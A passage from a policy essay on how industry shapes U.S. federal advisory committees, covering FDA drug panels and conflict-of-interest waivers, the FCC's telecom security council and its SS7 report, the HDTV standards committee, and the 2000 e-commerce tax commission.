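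The example leaves out persuasion. A respected specialist with ties might sway colleagues who have none, and removing only the specialist's vote from the count would then miss most of the effect. Lurie and colleagues checked whether panels with a larger share of members with ties voted more favorably and found no relationship, though their sample was small.

### Payments after the vote

The disclosure and waiver rules cover members' interests while they serve. Charles Piller's investigation for Science (2018) looked at what companies paid members afterward. He used a federal database of payments from 2013 through 2016 to examine 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs that FDA approved between 2008 and 2014.

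Forty of the physicians received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from companies whose drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Twenty-six of them received more than $100,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

One of the drugs was Brilinta, AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug, which a panel endorsed 7 to 1 in 2010. AstraZeneca and competing companies later paid or reimbursed one of the panelists, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, more than $200,000 for lodging, lectures and consulting. Halperin said the prospect of such money had not affected his vote, but he agreed that expecting a future reward could bias people.

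These payments do not show that anyone traded a vote for money. Companies and the FDA want advice from the same leading specialists, so many of the physicians might have received the money however they voted. The evidence would be stronger if companies had later paid a drug's supporters more than its equally prominent opponents. A ban on later payments would be difficult to design. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, thought the idea was worth discussing despite the risk of losing some experts.

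Piller's findings about earlier payments are more damaging to the existing system. He checked the journal articles of the 17 physicians who received the most money after their votes. Eleven had acknowledged support from competitors at about the time they served on a panel, and five of these had also acknowledged support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. FDA had not publicly mentioned any of these ties or issued waivers for them. Some of the physicians may have told FDA, which could have decided that the payments did not disqualify them. Halperin said he had disclosed his ties, but FDA could not find his forms.

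Undisclosed ties also weaken the voting studies. If a researcher counts a paid consultant as having no ties, the tied and untied groups will look more alike than they are. The studies may therefore understate the link between money and votes.

### The cap on waivers

Before 2002, an FDA official usually announced only that a member had received a conflict-of-interest waiver. Draft guidance issued in January 2002 called for more detail at meetings on specific products, including the type of interest, its dollar range and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. FDA must now post the details of a member's interest, and its reasons for granting the waiver, at least 15 days before a meeting.

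Congress went further in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which limited how many waivers FDA could grant. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes the limit as a share of all places at meetings, falling five points a year from 95 percent in fiscal 2008 to 75 percent in 2012. The percentages make more sense as fractions of the earlier waiver rate, because a rule that let 95 percent of participants have waivers would have restricted very little. On that reading, if FDA had been granting 10 waivers for every 100 places, it could have granted at most 7.5 by 2012.

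Waivers became less common, and two studies that GAO reviewed linked the decline after late 2008 to the law. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers remained rare. From fiscal 2015 through 2024, the number FDA granted each year stayed below 4 percent of the number of meeting participants. FDA may have become used to choosing other experts, or to excluding people it would once have let in.

Excluding experts can leave a panel without knowledge it needs. Lurie and colleagues note that no cardiologist took part in a meeting on muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that raised concerns about heart damage, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. They still thought the FDA could find people without conflicts, since 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent. Halperin thought panels had to accept some conflicts to get expertise,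 and told Piller that experienced specialists were preferable to "a bunch of unconflicted high school students".

Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) provides the best evidence on this tradeoff. Using FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, were more strongly related to their votes than conflicts were.

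After Congress tightened the rules, the average expertise of panel members fell sharply and votes for approval increased. Rules meant to protect panels from drug companies may therefore have helped the companies, perhaps because leading specialists are better at finding weaknesses in a company's evidence. But the comparison is between two periods, and the drugs under review may also have changed. The result is a reason to check who replaces the experts a conflict rule excludes, though it does not show that every such rule has this effect.

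### What FDA still keeps private

In its March 2026 report, GAO looked closely at the two committees that review opioids. They met 17 times between June 2018 and May 2025, and FDA sent members 496 invitations. Members did not participate because of conflicts 15 times. FDA granted one waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies, and posted the waiver's details 18 days before the meeting.

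FDA's other drug committees sent 2,566 invitations from June 2018 through fiscal 2024, which led to 123 recusals and 51 waivers. Nearly half of the waivers were for the cancer drugs committee. That committee also had the most recusals, so FDA did not waive every conflict there.

The public can see individual waivers but not how FDA decides whether someone has a financial conflict or should take part. FDA's 2008 guidance set out a ten-step process for these decisions, but the agency withdrew it in 2019, planning to update it for the 2012 law, which also required new guidance. Officials had drafted a replacement by July 2025 but had not published it by March 2026.

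Officials also told GAO that they relied on members' disclosures and did not check other sources, which they considered unreliable or not directly relevant. The journal articles Piller used suggest that other sources can be useful, at least for finding questions to ask.

GAO recommended that FDA set a timetable for the guidance, publish its current method in the meantime and explain how it screens guest speakers. FDA can let a guest speaker with a conflict take part without a formal waiver if the speaker acknowledges the conflict at the meeting. The health department agreed with the recommendations.

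FDA also lets some members take part when a relationship might make them look biased but does not count as a financial conflict under the criminal statute. It granted 123 of these approvals from fiscal 2018 through 2024. It does not publish them, and officials said ethics regulations generally forbid it.

This gap matters most for the members who represent patients and consumers. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 drug committee meetings from 2013 through 2022. (Kanter is the Pham-Kanter of the 2014 voting study.) At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the drug's sponsor was one of the donors. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed a group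 had no drug-company donors if they could not find its donor list.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes, and a patient group may have its own reasons to want a new drug approved. But a member who seems to speak for patients may have more credibility than one who openly speaks for a company. FDA's disclosure form covers such ties under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 percent of the form and has no question specifically about organizations.

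### Expert panels

In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of company influence. The effect on drug approvals was likely to be small, because the law requires industry representatives on drug committees and they don't vote.

FDA had also begun to seek advice from "expert panels" outside the committee system. It held five in 2025, on subjects including talc, menopause hormones and antidepressants in pregnancy. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarizes an article by Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard on how these panels differ from advisory committees. Committee members serve for years, discuss questions from FDA and vote after officials have checked them for conflicts. Expert panel speakers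 came for one event and gave short presentations. FDA did not screen them for conflicts beforehand or ask them to answer a question together.

Makary defended the new format in November 2025, when he announced that FDA would remove its strongest warnings from menopause hormone treatments. He called advisory committees bureaucratic, long and often conflicted, according to Inside Health Policy's *FDA To Proceed With 'Expert Panels' Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* (2025). Researchers told the publication that almost everyone on the hormone panel stood to gain financially from the change. Some panelists had said they expected more business for their medical practices.

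Financial interests on these panels did not always favor manufacturers. The Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *FDA 'Expert Panels' Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics* reports that one member of the talc panel had been a paid expert witness against companies that used talc in their products, and that nobody disclosed this at the meeting. A rule limited to payments from manufacturers would not have covered this work.

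Selecting panelists for their opinions may have mattered more than their financial ties. Hargreaves (2025) reported in *FDA Expert Panels Lack Balance in Pursuit of 'Gold Standard Science'* that nine of the ten speakers on the antidepressant panel stressed the drugs' risks. Daval and Kesselheim argued that FDA had already decided what to do when it asked for advice, although Makary said the hormone decision was "based on" the hormone panel.

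FDA may have found a way around FACA. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that a panel falls under the law only when an agency asks for advice from its members "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". FDA says that individuals on an expert panel may offer recommendations. Daval and Kesselheim thought a court might not accept that wording, because the panels so closely resemble advisory committees. Kanter agreed that the panels were probably unlawful but doubted that anyone would have enough at stake to sue. She expected a successful suit to improve disclosure and screening but not to stop officials from using panels to justify decisions they had already made.

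Meanwhile, the regular committees met less often. FDA held seven meetings in the first months of the second Trump administration, compared with 20 from February through July 2024, according to *FDA advisory committee system on life support* in the newsletter gooznews. The expert panels may have sped up the decline, but FDA was already consulting fewer drug committees between 2010 and 2021.

A return to regular committees would not by itself prevent officials from choosing advisers who agree with them. In July 2026, one such committee considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to make custom medicines from certain peptides (short chains of amino acids). Health Secretary Kennedy favored these peptides, but FDA had restricted them three years earlier over safety concerns, and nobody had tested them rigorously for the uses under discussion. The committee's members included people who promoted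 peptides (ABC News, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, 2026), and FDA staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*).

The committee narrowly backed four peptides, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). The vote on two of them was 8 to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. The six votes against at least left a public record of disagreement, which the expert panels could not provide because they took no votes.

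On September 30, 2026, FDA (2026) invited applications for vacant seats across its committees, including seats for consumer representatives. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said the committees offered "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny". But FDA's regulations allow the commissioner or the health secretary to appoint members outside the usual nomination process.

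## Who drafts the report: working groups on telephone network security

The FDA's drug panels vote in public on individual products, so anyone can see how each member voted. Committees that advise on a whole technology often vote on a long report instead, and a smaller working group has usually settled the wording before the full committee meets.

The FCC chairman chooses the topics for the agency's main committee on network security, appoints a working group for each and names its co-chairs. The group's members don't have to sit on the full committee. They can meet informally, and a lead editor turns their comments into successive drafts. The full committee then votes on the result at an open meeting.

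The co-chairs and the lead editor therefore have a good deal of power, since they steer the discussion and can decide which suggested changes go into the next draft. A committee member who wants to reopen a point at the final vote has to challenge a group that has spent months on the subject. FACA's open-meeting and balance rules usually don't apply to the stages before that vote, because working groups are generally exempt.

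According to the FCC's own website, the full committee may not "rubber stamp" a working group's recommendations. But *Industry Influence on an FCC Advisory Panel*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites several people familiar with the process who said the committee often did so. The committee's workload makes this easy to believe. It adopted nineteen reports between March 2015 and March 2017. At one meeting in June 2016, it approved two reports, created a new working group and heard updates from several others.

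### The council and its members

In the summer of 1991, telephone service failed for hours at a time in Los Angeles, Washington, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, disrupting emergency services and air traffic control. A coding mistake in call-routing software caused the outages. POGO's *How Industry Influence at the FCC Risks Our Digital Security* describes how the FCC responded by requiring carriers to report outages and by setting up an advisory committee, the Network Reliability Council. The council is now the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC).

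POGO looked up the affiliations of 183 members who had served since March 2011, when cybersecurity became part of the council's mission. It counted members as industry if they worked at a for-profit company or were affiliated with an industry trade group. By that test, 124 of them, or about 68 percent, came from industry. More than 80 percent of the working groups had a chair or co-chair from industry.

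POGO's classification ignores indirect ties to industry. It counted Joseph Lorenzo Hall as a civil society member, although his employer, the Center for Democracy & Technology, received 43 percent of its 2018 revenue from corporations, including Verizon. The center says its donors have no influence over its work. Hall could not recall the council having any substantive effect during his time on it, and he largely blamed industry's influence.

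Industry's share of the council changed little as the council shrank. Industry had 37 of 57 members in 2013–2015 and 15 of 22 in 2017–2019, according to POGO figures in Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2019). In June 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Ajit Pai, then the FCC chairman, how a council with 15 industry members and one from civil society could be balanced (U.S. Congress, 2019).

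In the FCC's reply letter (2020), Pai wrote that people qualified to advise on complex technical matters often work in the private sector. He also argued that broadcasters, carriers, equipment makers and software vendors rarely, if ever, share a single position, and pointed to members from firefighters' and 911 organizations.

Pai's argument works for many of the council's subjects, since a broadcaster and a wireless carrier may well disagree about how to send emergency alerts. It is weaker when the question is whether the FCC should impose binding security rules on the whole sector, because competing companies can all prefer to avoid a new regulation.

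Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from November 2013 to January 2017, had once run CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. He told POGO that he and his staff had asked industry whom to appoint, and that this was necessary to get companies to take part. He also valued the council as a flexible way to respond to changing threats. In a 2015 council report, telecommunications companies voluntarily committed to applying a cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

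But Wheeler also said that companies resisted when the FCC asked them to report on their compliance and share information about security incidents. Without those reports, the FCC could not easily tell whether the companies were keeping their commitments.

### The SS7 working group

The software that failed in 1991 was part of Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), which telephone networks around the world use to set up calls and exchange text messages. SS7 dates from a time when a few carriers connected their networks and trusted one another. Many more companies have since gained access, and someone who abuses that access may be able to locate a phone or intercept its calls and texts.

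A panel advising President Clinton warned about SS7 in 1997, and in 2008 researchers demonstrated that hackers could use it to locate phones. According to POGO, the FCC gave the problem little attention until 2016, when Representative Ted Lieu let *60 Minutes* show how researchers could spy on his phone.

That June the council formed a working group on SS7 and other older systems. David Simpson, who ran the FCC's public safety bureau, said the group would consider how to improve the authentication and encryption of SS7 traffic, according to NPSTC's *CSRIC Launches Group to Study Signaling System 7 Security* (2016).

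The group's final report, CSRIC's *Legacy Systems Risk Reductions* (2017), lists 20 members. Four worked for the Department of Homeland Security and one for NIST. The other 15 came from the private sector, including employees of AT&T, Verizon Wireless, T-Mobile and Sprint. None was an academic or a consumer advocate. One co-chair worked for Verisign, a network infrastructure company, and the other for iconectiv, a subsidiary of the equipment maker Ericsson. The lead editor was John Marinho, a vice president of CTIA.

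The FCC had good reason to want company engineers in the group because, according to the report, only a handful of people in the world specialized in securing the connections between mobile networks. The largest concentration of them was in groups run by the GSMA, an international trade association for mobile operators. The working group also consulted outside specialists, including a researcher from Security Research Labs.

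The group acknowledged reported evidence of attacks on American carriers. It recommended that companies monitor and filter traffic from other networks, check their own security and share information about threats. It also pointed out that nearly all SS7 traffic was legitimate, so carriers needed to avoid disrupting service with their defenses.

However, all nine of its recommendations to industry were voluntary, and six were to "continue" something. Its only request to the FCC was to consider giving the council more work on the subject.

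The report also endorsed the GSMA's security guidelines, which only GSMA members could read at the time. That may have been good advice, but outsiders could not check it. The report further recommended that companies continue an information-sharing pilot sponsored by CTIA, the lead editor's employer.

The group wrote in its report that without evidence of real attacks, security staff could not justify spending money on defenses, because threats seemed "theoretical and academic". This suggests that voluntary measures might not be enough, and is a reason to require companies to report attacks, or to install defenses whether or not they see a business case. The group instead favored voluntary sharing, possibly through a third party that would ensure companies were not penalized for what they reported.

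### Edits from Homeland Security

POGO obtained some of the group's emails through a Freedom of Information Act request. In August 2016 the Homeland Security experts objected to calling SS7 a "legacy" system, because the word implied that the technology and its dangers would soon disappear. The group kept the word. The experts were right that the technology would not soon disappear, and in 2024 the FCC still described it as part of the foundation of mobile networks. But the group's use of the word is weak evidence that companies were playing down the danger, because Simpson had used it himself when he announced the group.

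In September an FCC official told Marinho that the draft did not include Homeland Security's edits. Marinho replied that the edits had arrived too late and that he planned to add them to a later version. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote in May 2018 that department officials had told his office "the vast majority" of their edits to the final report "were rejected".

Marinho did not answer POGO's specific questions. CTIA said in a statement that the wireless industry was "committed to safeguarding consumer security and privacy" and worked closely with Homeland Security and the FCC, but it did not address the edits.

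POGO does not say what most of the edits were, so some may have been trivial or mistaken. Still, the choice of editor matters a lot. Here, a trade association's employee controlled a draft about the association's own members, and the public learned of government experts' objections only through a records request and a senator's letter.

Simpson also blamed the group for delay. He told POGO that the group's technical experts "knew the answer within the first couple months" and that some large carriers were already using the necessary filters. In his view, the council's reliance on consensus delayed the report until the Trump administration, which was less inclined to regulate.

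The emails support his complaint that the group moved slowly despite urging from FCC officials. But the group may have been working to its deadline. It issued a risk assessment in December 2016 and finished its final report in March 2017, just as the council's two-year term ended. Even an earlier report would have given Wheeler only a few months to write a rule before he left office in January 2017.

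### Who wanted binding rules

Former FCC staff told POGO that industry members had successfully pushed for voluntary compliance. But the country had thousands of smaller carriers, many of them rural, that were unlikely to prioritize the protections unless the FCC required them.

Government experts outside the working group wanted more than encouragement. In April 2017 the Department of Homeland Security warned that criminals, terrorists and foreign spies could exploit SS7, and said the government might need new legal powers to assess the risk independently. *Signalling Security in Telecom SS7/Diameter/5G* (2018), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, urged the European Commission to consider baseline security requirements for signalling. These experts had no obvious financial stake in stronger rules, though either agency might have gained influence from them.

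CTIA also lobbied outside the council. In May 2017 it sent Congress and Homeland Security a confidential paper opposing the department's call for more regulation. It had also opposed a draft NIST guideline that warned against using text messages to confirm people's identity online, and NIST dropped the warning from the final version. The companies might well have avoided binding rules on SS7 even if the FCC had never asked the council for advice.

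### Checking whether carriers complied

Soon after the council finished its report, Wyden and Lieu asked the FCC to force carriers to act, according to Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2017). In August the agency instead encouraged companies to adopt the recommendations voluntarily. In a letter from the FCC (2018), Pai told Wyden that the agency played "a supporting role" to Homeland Security on cybersecurity and did most of its work in this area through the council. He also said that carriers reported breaches of customer data to law enforcement rather than to the FCC.

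The council had meanwhile started another working group to study Diameter, a newer system that does much the same job as SS7 and has similar weaknesses. NPSTC's *CSRIC Offers Guidance on Network Security* identifies the group's chairman as Travis Russell of Oracle, who had belonged to the SS7 group. The Homeland Security experts who had objected to the first report were "not invited back", according to Wyden, and the department had one representative instead of four. This group also recommended only voluntary measures.

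Large carriers said they were following the advice. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024) says that AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon all described their protections against SS7 attacks when the agency asked in 2018. In July 2020 Pai announced that the industry had widely adopted the Diameter recommendations. But the companies were describing their own work, and some had begun filtering traffic before the SS7 report came out.

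In March 2024, after Wyden wrote to President Biden about foreign surveillance, the FCC opened a new inquiry. It asked carriers whether anyone had tracked customers through SS7 or Diameter since 2018, whether smaller companies had adopted protections, and whether anyone was auditing them. Seven years after the council's report, the FCC still lacked basic information about how well the council's advice was working.

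The most troubling answer came from Kevin Briggs, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. A Kevin Briggs from the department is also on the 2017 working group's membership list. The CISA official told the FCC about incidents as recent as 2022, and said he had seen apparently reliable information about abuses beyond location tracking, including the monitoring of calls and texts. EPIC, a privacy group, cited his account in its *Comment of Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), which called for mandatory reporting and audits.

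Briggs's account suggests that the problem continued but doesn't show why. Carriers may have ignored the recommendations, or followed them and found that attackers adapted. Foreign networks are also part of the problem, and the FCC cannot regulate most of them. Audits would at least have helped tell these explanations apart.

The council's work has sometimes led to binding rules. In his 2020 letter, Pai gave the example of emergency alerts on mobile phones. The council studied how precisely carriers could target the alerts, and the FCC invited public comment on the council's analysis. In 2016 the FCC required carriers to send alerts to an area that "best approximates" the one officials had chosen, and in 2018 it required them to match that area. So an industry majority on the council does not rule out regulation. However, the FCC treated alerts as its own responsibility, while Pai considered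 cybersecurity mainly another agency's job.

### Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, which American officials attribute to the Chinese government, was much larger than any publicly known SS7 attack on American carriers. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that hackers had access to at least nine American telecommunications companies for years, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers obtained records of whom people called and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent targets, including Donald Trump and JD Vance.

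Biden administration officials attributed these intrusions to failures in ordinary security, such as out-of-date software and poorly protected administrator accounts, so it would be wrong to blame the SS7 report. The council's 2015 report is more relevant, because it covered cybersecurity in general and left companies to apply NIST's framework voluntarily. Even so, the companies were responsible for their own networks, and the FCC could have proposed a rule without the council's permission. It is impossible to know whether a rule would have kept out such capable attackers, although the officials thought basic precautions would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier".

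In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, as TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) explains. The FCC also proposed that companies certify each year that they have a plan to manage cybersecurity risks.

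The commission reversed itself that November by a vote of 2 to 1. The FCC (2025) called the earlier ruling unlawful and ineffective, and said months of talks with carriers had shown their security was improving. CTIA and two other trade associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying it let companies keep "the agility they need". But Gomez (2025) said in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that Salt Typhoon had shown "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix their vulnerabilities.

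The FCC still issues some binding security rules. In June 2026 it required participants in the national emergency alert systems to use strong passwords, firewalls and timely software updates, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). Officials said basic precautions like these had been missing at the companies Salt Typhoon breached. The agency's objection to the January 2025 ruling was therefore not to security rules in general, and part of it concerned the limits of the wiretapping law.

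Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz proposed another working group in September 2026. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that it would sit within the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and bring together carriers, suppliers, experts and officials. The group would have 18 months to write voluntary practices for the industry. Unlike the 2017 recommendations, these practices would come with a certification process, in which independent assessors would check a company's security. Certification would help show whether the practices were in use, but only at companies that volunteered for an assessment.

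### The council chartered in 2026

The council's current two-year charter began on March 26, 2026. The FCC (2026) named 56 members, including co-chairs from Ericsson and the Justice Department. About 38 work for companies or trade associations, almost exactly the proportion POGO found for the years after 2011. The others include several representatives of 911 services and of people with disabilities.

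Only one member is listed as a special government employee. The FCC requires every member to disclose interests in the companies it regulates and to pass an ethics review, which is more than the Commerce Department requires of its representatives. But a company that nominates someone to a working group must confirm that it supports the choice, and the FCC expects the representative's actions to be legally binding on the company. A representative appointed on those terms has little freedom to recommend something the company opposes.

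Each of the six working groups has at least one co-chair who works for a company or trade association, and in four groups both co-chairs do. Marinho, who edited the SS7 report, now helps lead a group on the misuse of large banks of SIM cards. The groups were due to announce their members and plans at a council meeting in September.

The group on network security will study ransomware and long-running intrusions by skilled attackers. Its co-chairs work for Ericsson and Verizon. Verizon was among the companies that Salt Typhoon breached, so its staff may know a lot about how such attacks succeed, but they will also help decide how much of that goes into the report.

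## Deciding by tests or by votes: digital television and the early internet

The telephone security group edited a draft until its members could accept it. Earlier committees on television and the internet used other methods. One compared rival products in a laboratory, another needed a two-thirds vote, and a third set out options and left the choice to the agency.

### Testing television systems

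High-definition television has roughly twice the horizontal and vertical resolution of older television. By 1987 Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, had built and demonstrated a system, and officials in Washington worried that the United States would fall behind. That year the FCC created the Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service to help it choose an American standard, the common technical format for broadcasts and television sets.

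The FCC Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service had 25 members, mostly senior people from broadcasting, cable, electronics, film and telephone companies. Its chairman, Richard Wiley, was a communications lawyer who had once run the FCC. Most organizations with a system in the contest had nonvoting seats, according to its *Advisory Committee Final Report and Recommendation* (1995). Zenith executive Jerry Pearlman, however, was a full member. By some estimates more than a thousand people took part in the work, mainly in subgroups that met in public.

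The government gave the committee no money. Members donated $134,000 for expenses such as postage and photocopying. Broadcasting and electronics companies put more than $15 million into the main laboratory, in Alexandria, Virginia, and the contestants paid another $7.5 million in fees. Industry therefore supplied the committee's members and paid for the tests, but no single company controlled the tests. The cable industry ran its own tests in the same building, and a Canadian government laboratory organized the viewing trials.

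The committee went through six main steps:

1. It ruled in 1988 that it would evaluate only systems that existed as working hardware. It had received 23 proposals, many of them little more than concepts, and mergers and withdrawals soon reduced these to a handful.
2. It wrote detailed test plans and chose criteria, including picture and sound quality, use of the airwaves, cost, and how well a system would work with other media.
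3. From mid-1991 to the end of 1992, the laboratories tested the systems one at a time under simulated broadcast and cable conditions. Ordinary viewers compared each system's pictures with a studio-quality reference, not with a rival's pictures.
4. A panel of technical experts met for four days in early 1993 to consider the results.
5. After the remaining contestants had merged their systems, the laboratories tested the combined prototype between March and August 1995. Engineers also tried it out over the air in Charlotte, North Carolina.
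6. The full committee approved its recommendation on November 28, 1995.

All 23 original proposals were analog. In TV Technology's *Richard Wiley Recalls The Grand Alliance On Its 25th Anniversary*, Wiley says that a CBS executive told him about a digital system shortly before entries closed on June 1, 1990. He went to see it and told its maker, General Instrument, that the company could enter if it paid the same $175,000 testing fee as everyone else. Three of the other four high-definition contestants then switched to digital. The committee had to redesign many of its tests, and the switch to digital delayed its work by at least two years.

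NHK kept its analog design, and the panel found all four digital systems superior to it. That finding is the best evidence that testing changed the advice. In 1984 an American industry standards group had backed a format based on NHK's as a world standard for producing programs. A committee deciding by consensus in 1988 would have had only analog systems to choose from. Japan and Europe later turned to digital broadcasting too.

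### From contest to merger

The tests eliminated the analog system but produced no winner. The panel found that each digital system still had shortcomings, and the contestants were already copying one another's improvements. In February 1993 the committee told them they could either pay for another round of tests or combine their designs.

Wiley pushed hard for a merger. When the final talks broke down over how to scan the picture, he went to the hotel where the contestants were meeting and got them to agree on the features their designs shared, a wide screen and more than a thousand lines. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the last to give in. In May 1993 it joined AT&T, General Instrument, Philips, Thomson, Zenith and the David Sarnoff Research Center in what they called the Grand Alliance.

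Money was another reason the contestants merged. TV Technology's *The American DTV Platform*, by an engineer who had worked on the prototype, says the winner could expect billions of dollars in patent license fees and the losers would get nothing. A merger guaranteed everyone a share. Wiley thought it also avoided years of litigation. But before the merger, the FCC could have asked each contestant how much it would charge for its patents, and afterward they had no competitors to bid against.

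The committee had six groups of experts review the alliance's design for months, and they changed it considerably. The laboratories then compared the prototype with the four earlier digital systems and published its failures, such as missing its target for diagonal resolution by 8 percent in one format. Wiley credited the open meetings, where each company's engineers had to defend their work in front of rivals who understood it.

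The committee was less generous to a late challenger. In 1994 a group of companies proposed COFDM, a different way of transmitting the signal. They had to show that it was "demonstrably superior" to the method the committee had already approved, and the experts decided that it was not ready for testing and had not been shown to be better in most markets. Developers in Europe and Asia continued to work on COFDM. The committee could not have reopened the contest for every new idea, but requiring challengers to prove superiority favored the alliance.

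### Picture formats and free channels

The hardest technical dispute was over scanning. Interlaced scanning sends every other line of a picture and then fills in the gaps, while progressive scanning sends all the lines in order. Interlacing allowed more lines in the same channel, but progressive scanning suited computers better. The committee included both because its tests had found advantages in each. Everyone agreed that a progressive picture with more than a thousand lines, shown 60 times a second, would be best, but nobody could yet compress it enough to broadcast.

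The FCC did not expect digital television to matter to computer companies when it chose the committee's original members. By 1995 Microsoft and Digital Equipment had seats, and a large computer trade association had endorsed the compromise. Another coalition of computer companies, which had not taken part in the committee's work, lobbied the FCC through 1996 to require progressive scanning only. FCC chairman Reed Hundt sympathized, and the agency delayed approving the standard.

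Commissioner Susan Ness eventually made the two sides negotiate. They agreed to take the list of 18 picture formats out of the federal rules, and the FCC adopted the rest of the standard on December 24, 1996. A group of filmmakers who wanted stations to show movies in their original shape got nothing, partly because they had little money for lobbying.

The tests helped even less in deciding what broadcasters should pay for the airwaves. The FCC planned to lend each station a second channel so that people with old sets could keep watching during the changeover. *The American DTV Platform* says that local stations initially cared less about high definition than about keeping those frequencies away from mobile services. Peter Fannon, who ran the Alexandria laboratory, disagreed. In *Digital's Early Days* (TV Technology, 2009), he says that broadcasters feared satellites would bypass them, and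 that most were indifferent or opposed to the new technology at first.

Digital technology made the second channel more valuable because a station could use it to carry several ordinary programs or sell data services. In *The Challenge of Choice*, Wiley (1996) acknowledged that the FCC might want payment if stations used the channel for more profitable services instead of high definition. He thought stations should have some flexibility but still have to offer high definition, which had been the main reason for reserving the channels. The laboratories could measure how well a system used a channel, but not whether the public would have gained more from an auction. The FCC never asked the committee that question, and the broadcasters on the committee had no reason to raise it.

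The committee's advice disappointed every contestant that had hoped to win outright. It required broadcasters to buy expensive equipment, but it also supported their case for free channels. Some outside groups, including a federal task force's subgroup and a government-sponsored workshop, supported the mix of picture formats, though MIT still favored progressive scanning alone. The government adopted nearly everything the committee recommended. By the standard's tenth anniversary, most prime-time programs were in high definition, and about 30 percent of households had digital television. Taxpayers were going to subsidize converter boxes for people with older sets.

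### Two-thirds for an internet tax plan

In 1998 Congress barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that discriminated against online commerce. It also created the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce to recommend what policy should follow. The main dispute was over sales tax. A seller had to collect a state's tax only if it had a physical presence in that state, so local stores had to charge tax that many online sellers did not.

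Companies held a minority of the commission's 19 seats. The law gave three seats to federal officials, eight to state and local governments and eight to business and consumer interests. Six of the business and consumer seats went to executives of AT&T, America Online, Time Warner, MCI WorldCom, Charles Schwab and the computer maker Gateway. The other two went to Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and a consultant from an internet marketing association. The law mentioned local retailers among the groups to be represented, but none of these eight members came from a traditional store chain.

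The commission could make a formal recommendation only if two-thirds of its members agreed, which meant 13 votes. Its chairman, Virginia governor James Gilmore, and the business members put together a plan with these main parts:

- a five-year ban on taxing digital goods, such as downloaded music, and their counterparts in stores;
- a list of ties to a state, such as having an affiliated company there, that would not by themselves make a seller collect its sales tax;
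- a permanent ban on taxing internet access;
- repeal of the 3 percent federal tax on telephone service;
- a uniform sales tax law, which state officials would help draft, and a new commission to monitor progress.

*Commission Fails To Reach Consensus on E-Commerce* (Jones, 2000), written for the U.S. Conference of Mayors, reported that the plan closely matched the members' interests. The ban on taxing digital goods would help America Online and Time Warner, and repeal of the telephone tax would help AT&T and MCI WorldCom. The rules on local affiliates would help Schwab and Gateway, which had just turned its 240 stores into affiliates. The mayors opposed the plan because they expected to lose revenue, but the overlap is clear from the proposals themselves.

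In March 2000 the plan received 11 votes, from the six executives and five members whom Jones described as anti-tax. Business members had nearly reached a deal with the governors of Utah and Washington and the mayor of Dallas, but the two sides could not agree on which ties to a state should count as a physical presence.

The Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce told Congress in its final report that only three sets of proposals had won two-thirds support. Fifteen members backed measures to help poor families get online, sixteen backed studying the privacy risks of tax collection, and eighteen backed a standstill on tariffs. None of these addressed the dispute that had led Congress to create the commission.

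The 11 members then changed the commission's rules so they could send their plan to Congress anyway. Senate majority leader Trent Lott had encouraged them, while a bipartisan group of four senators had urged them to respect the two-thirds requirement. The commission approved the report by 10 votes to 8, according to InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress*. The report at least labeled the tax plan a majority proposal, not a formal recommendation.

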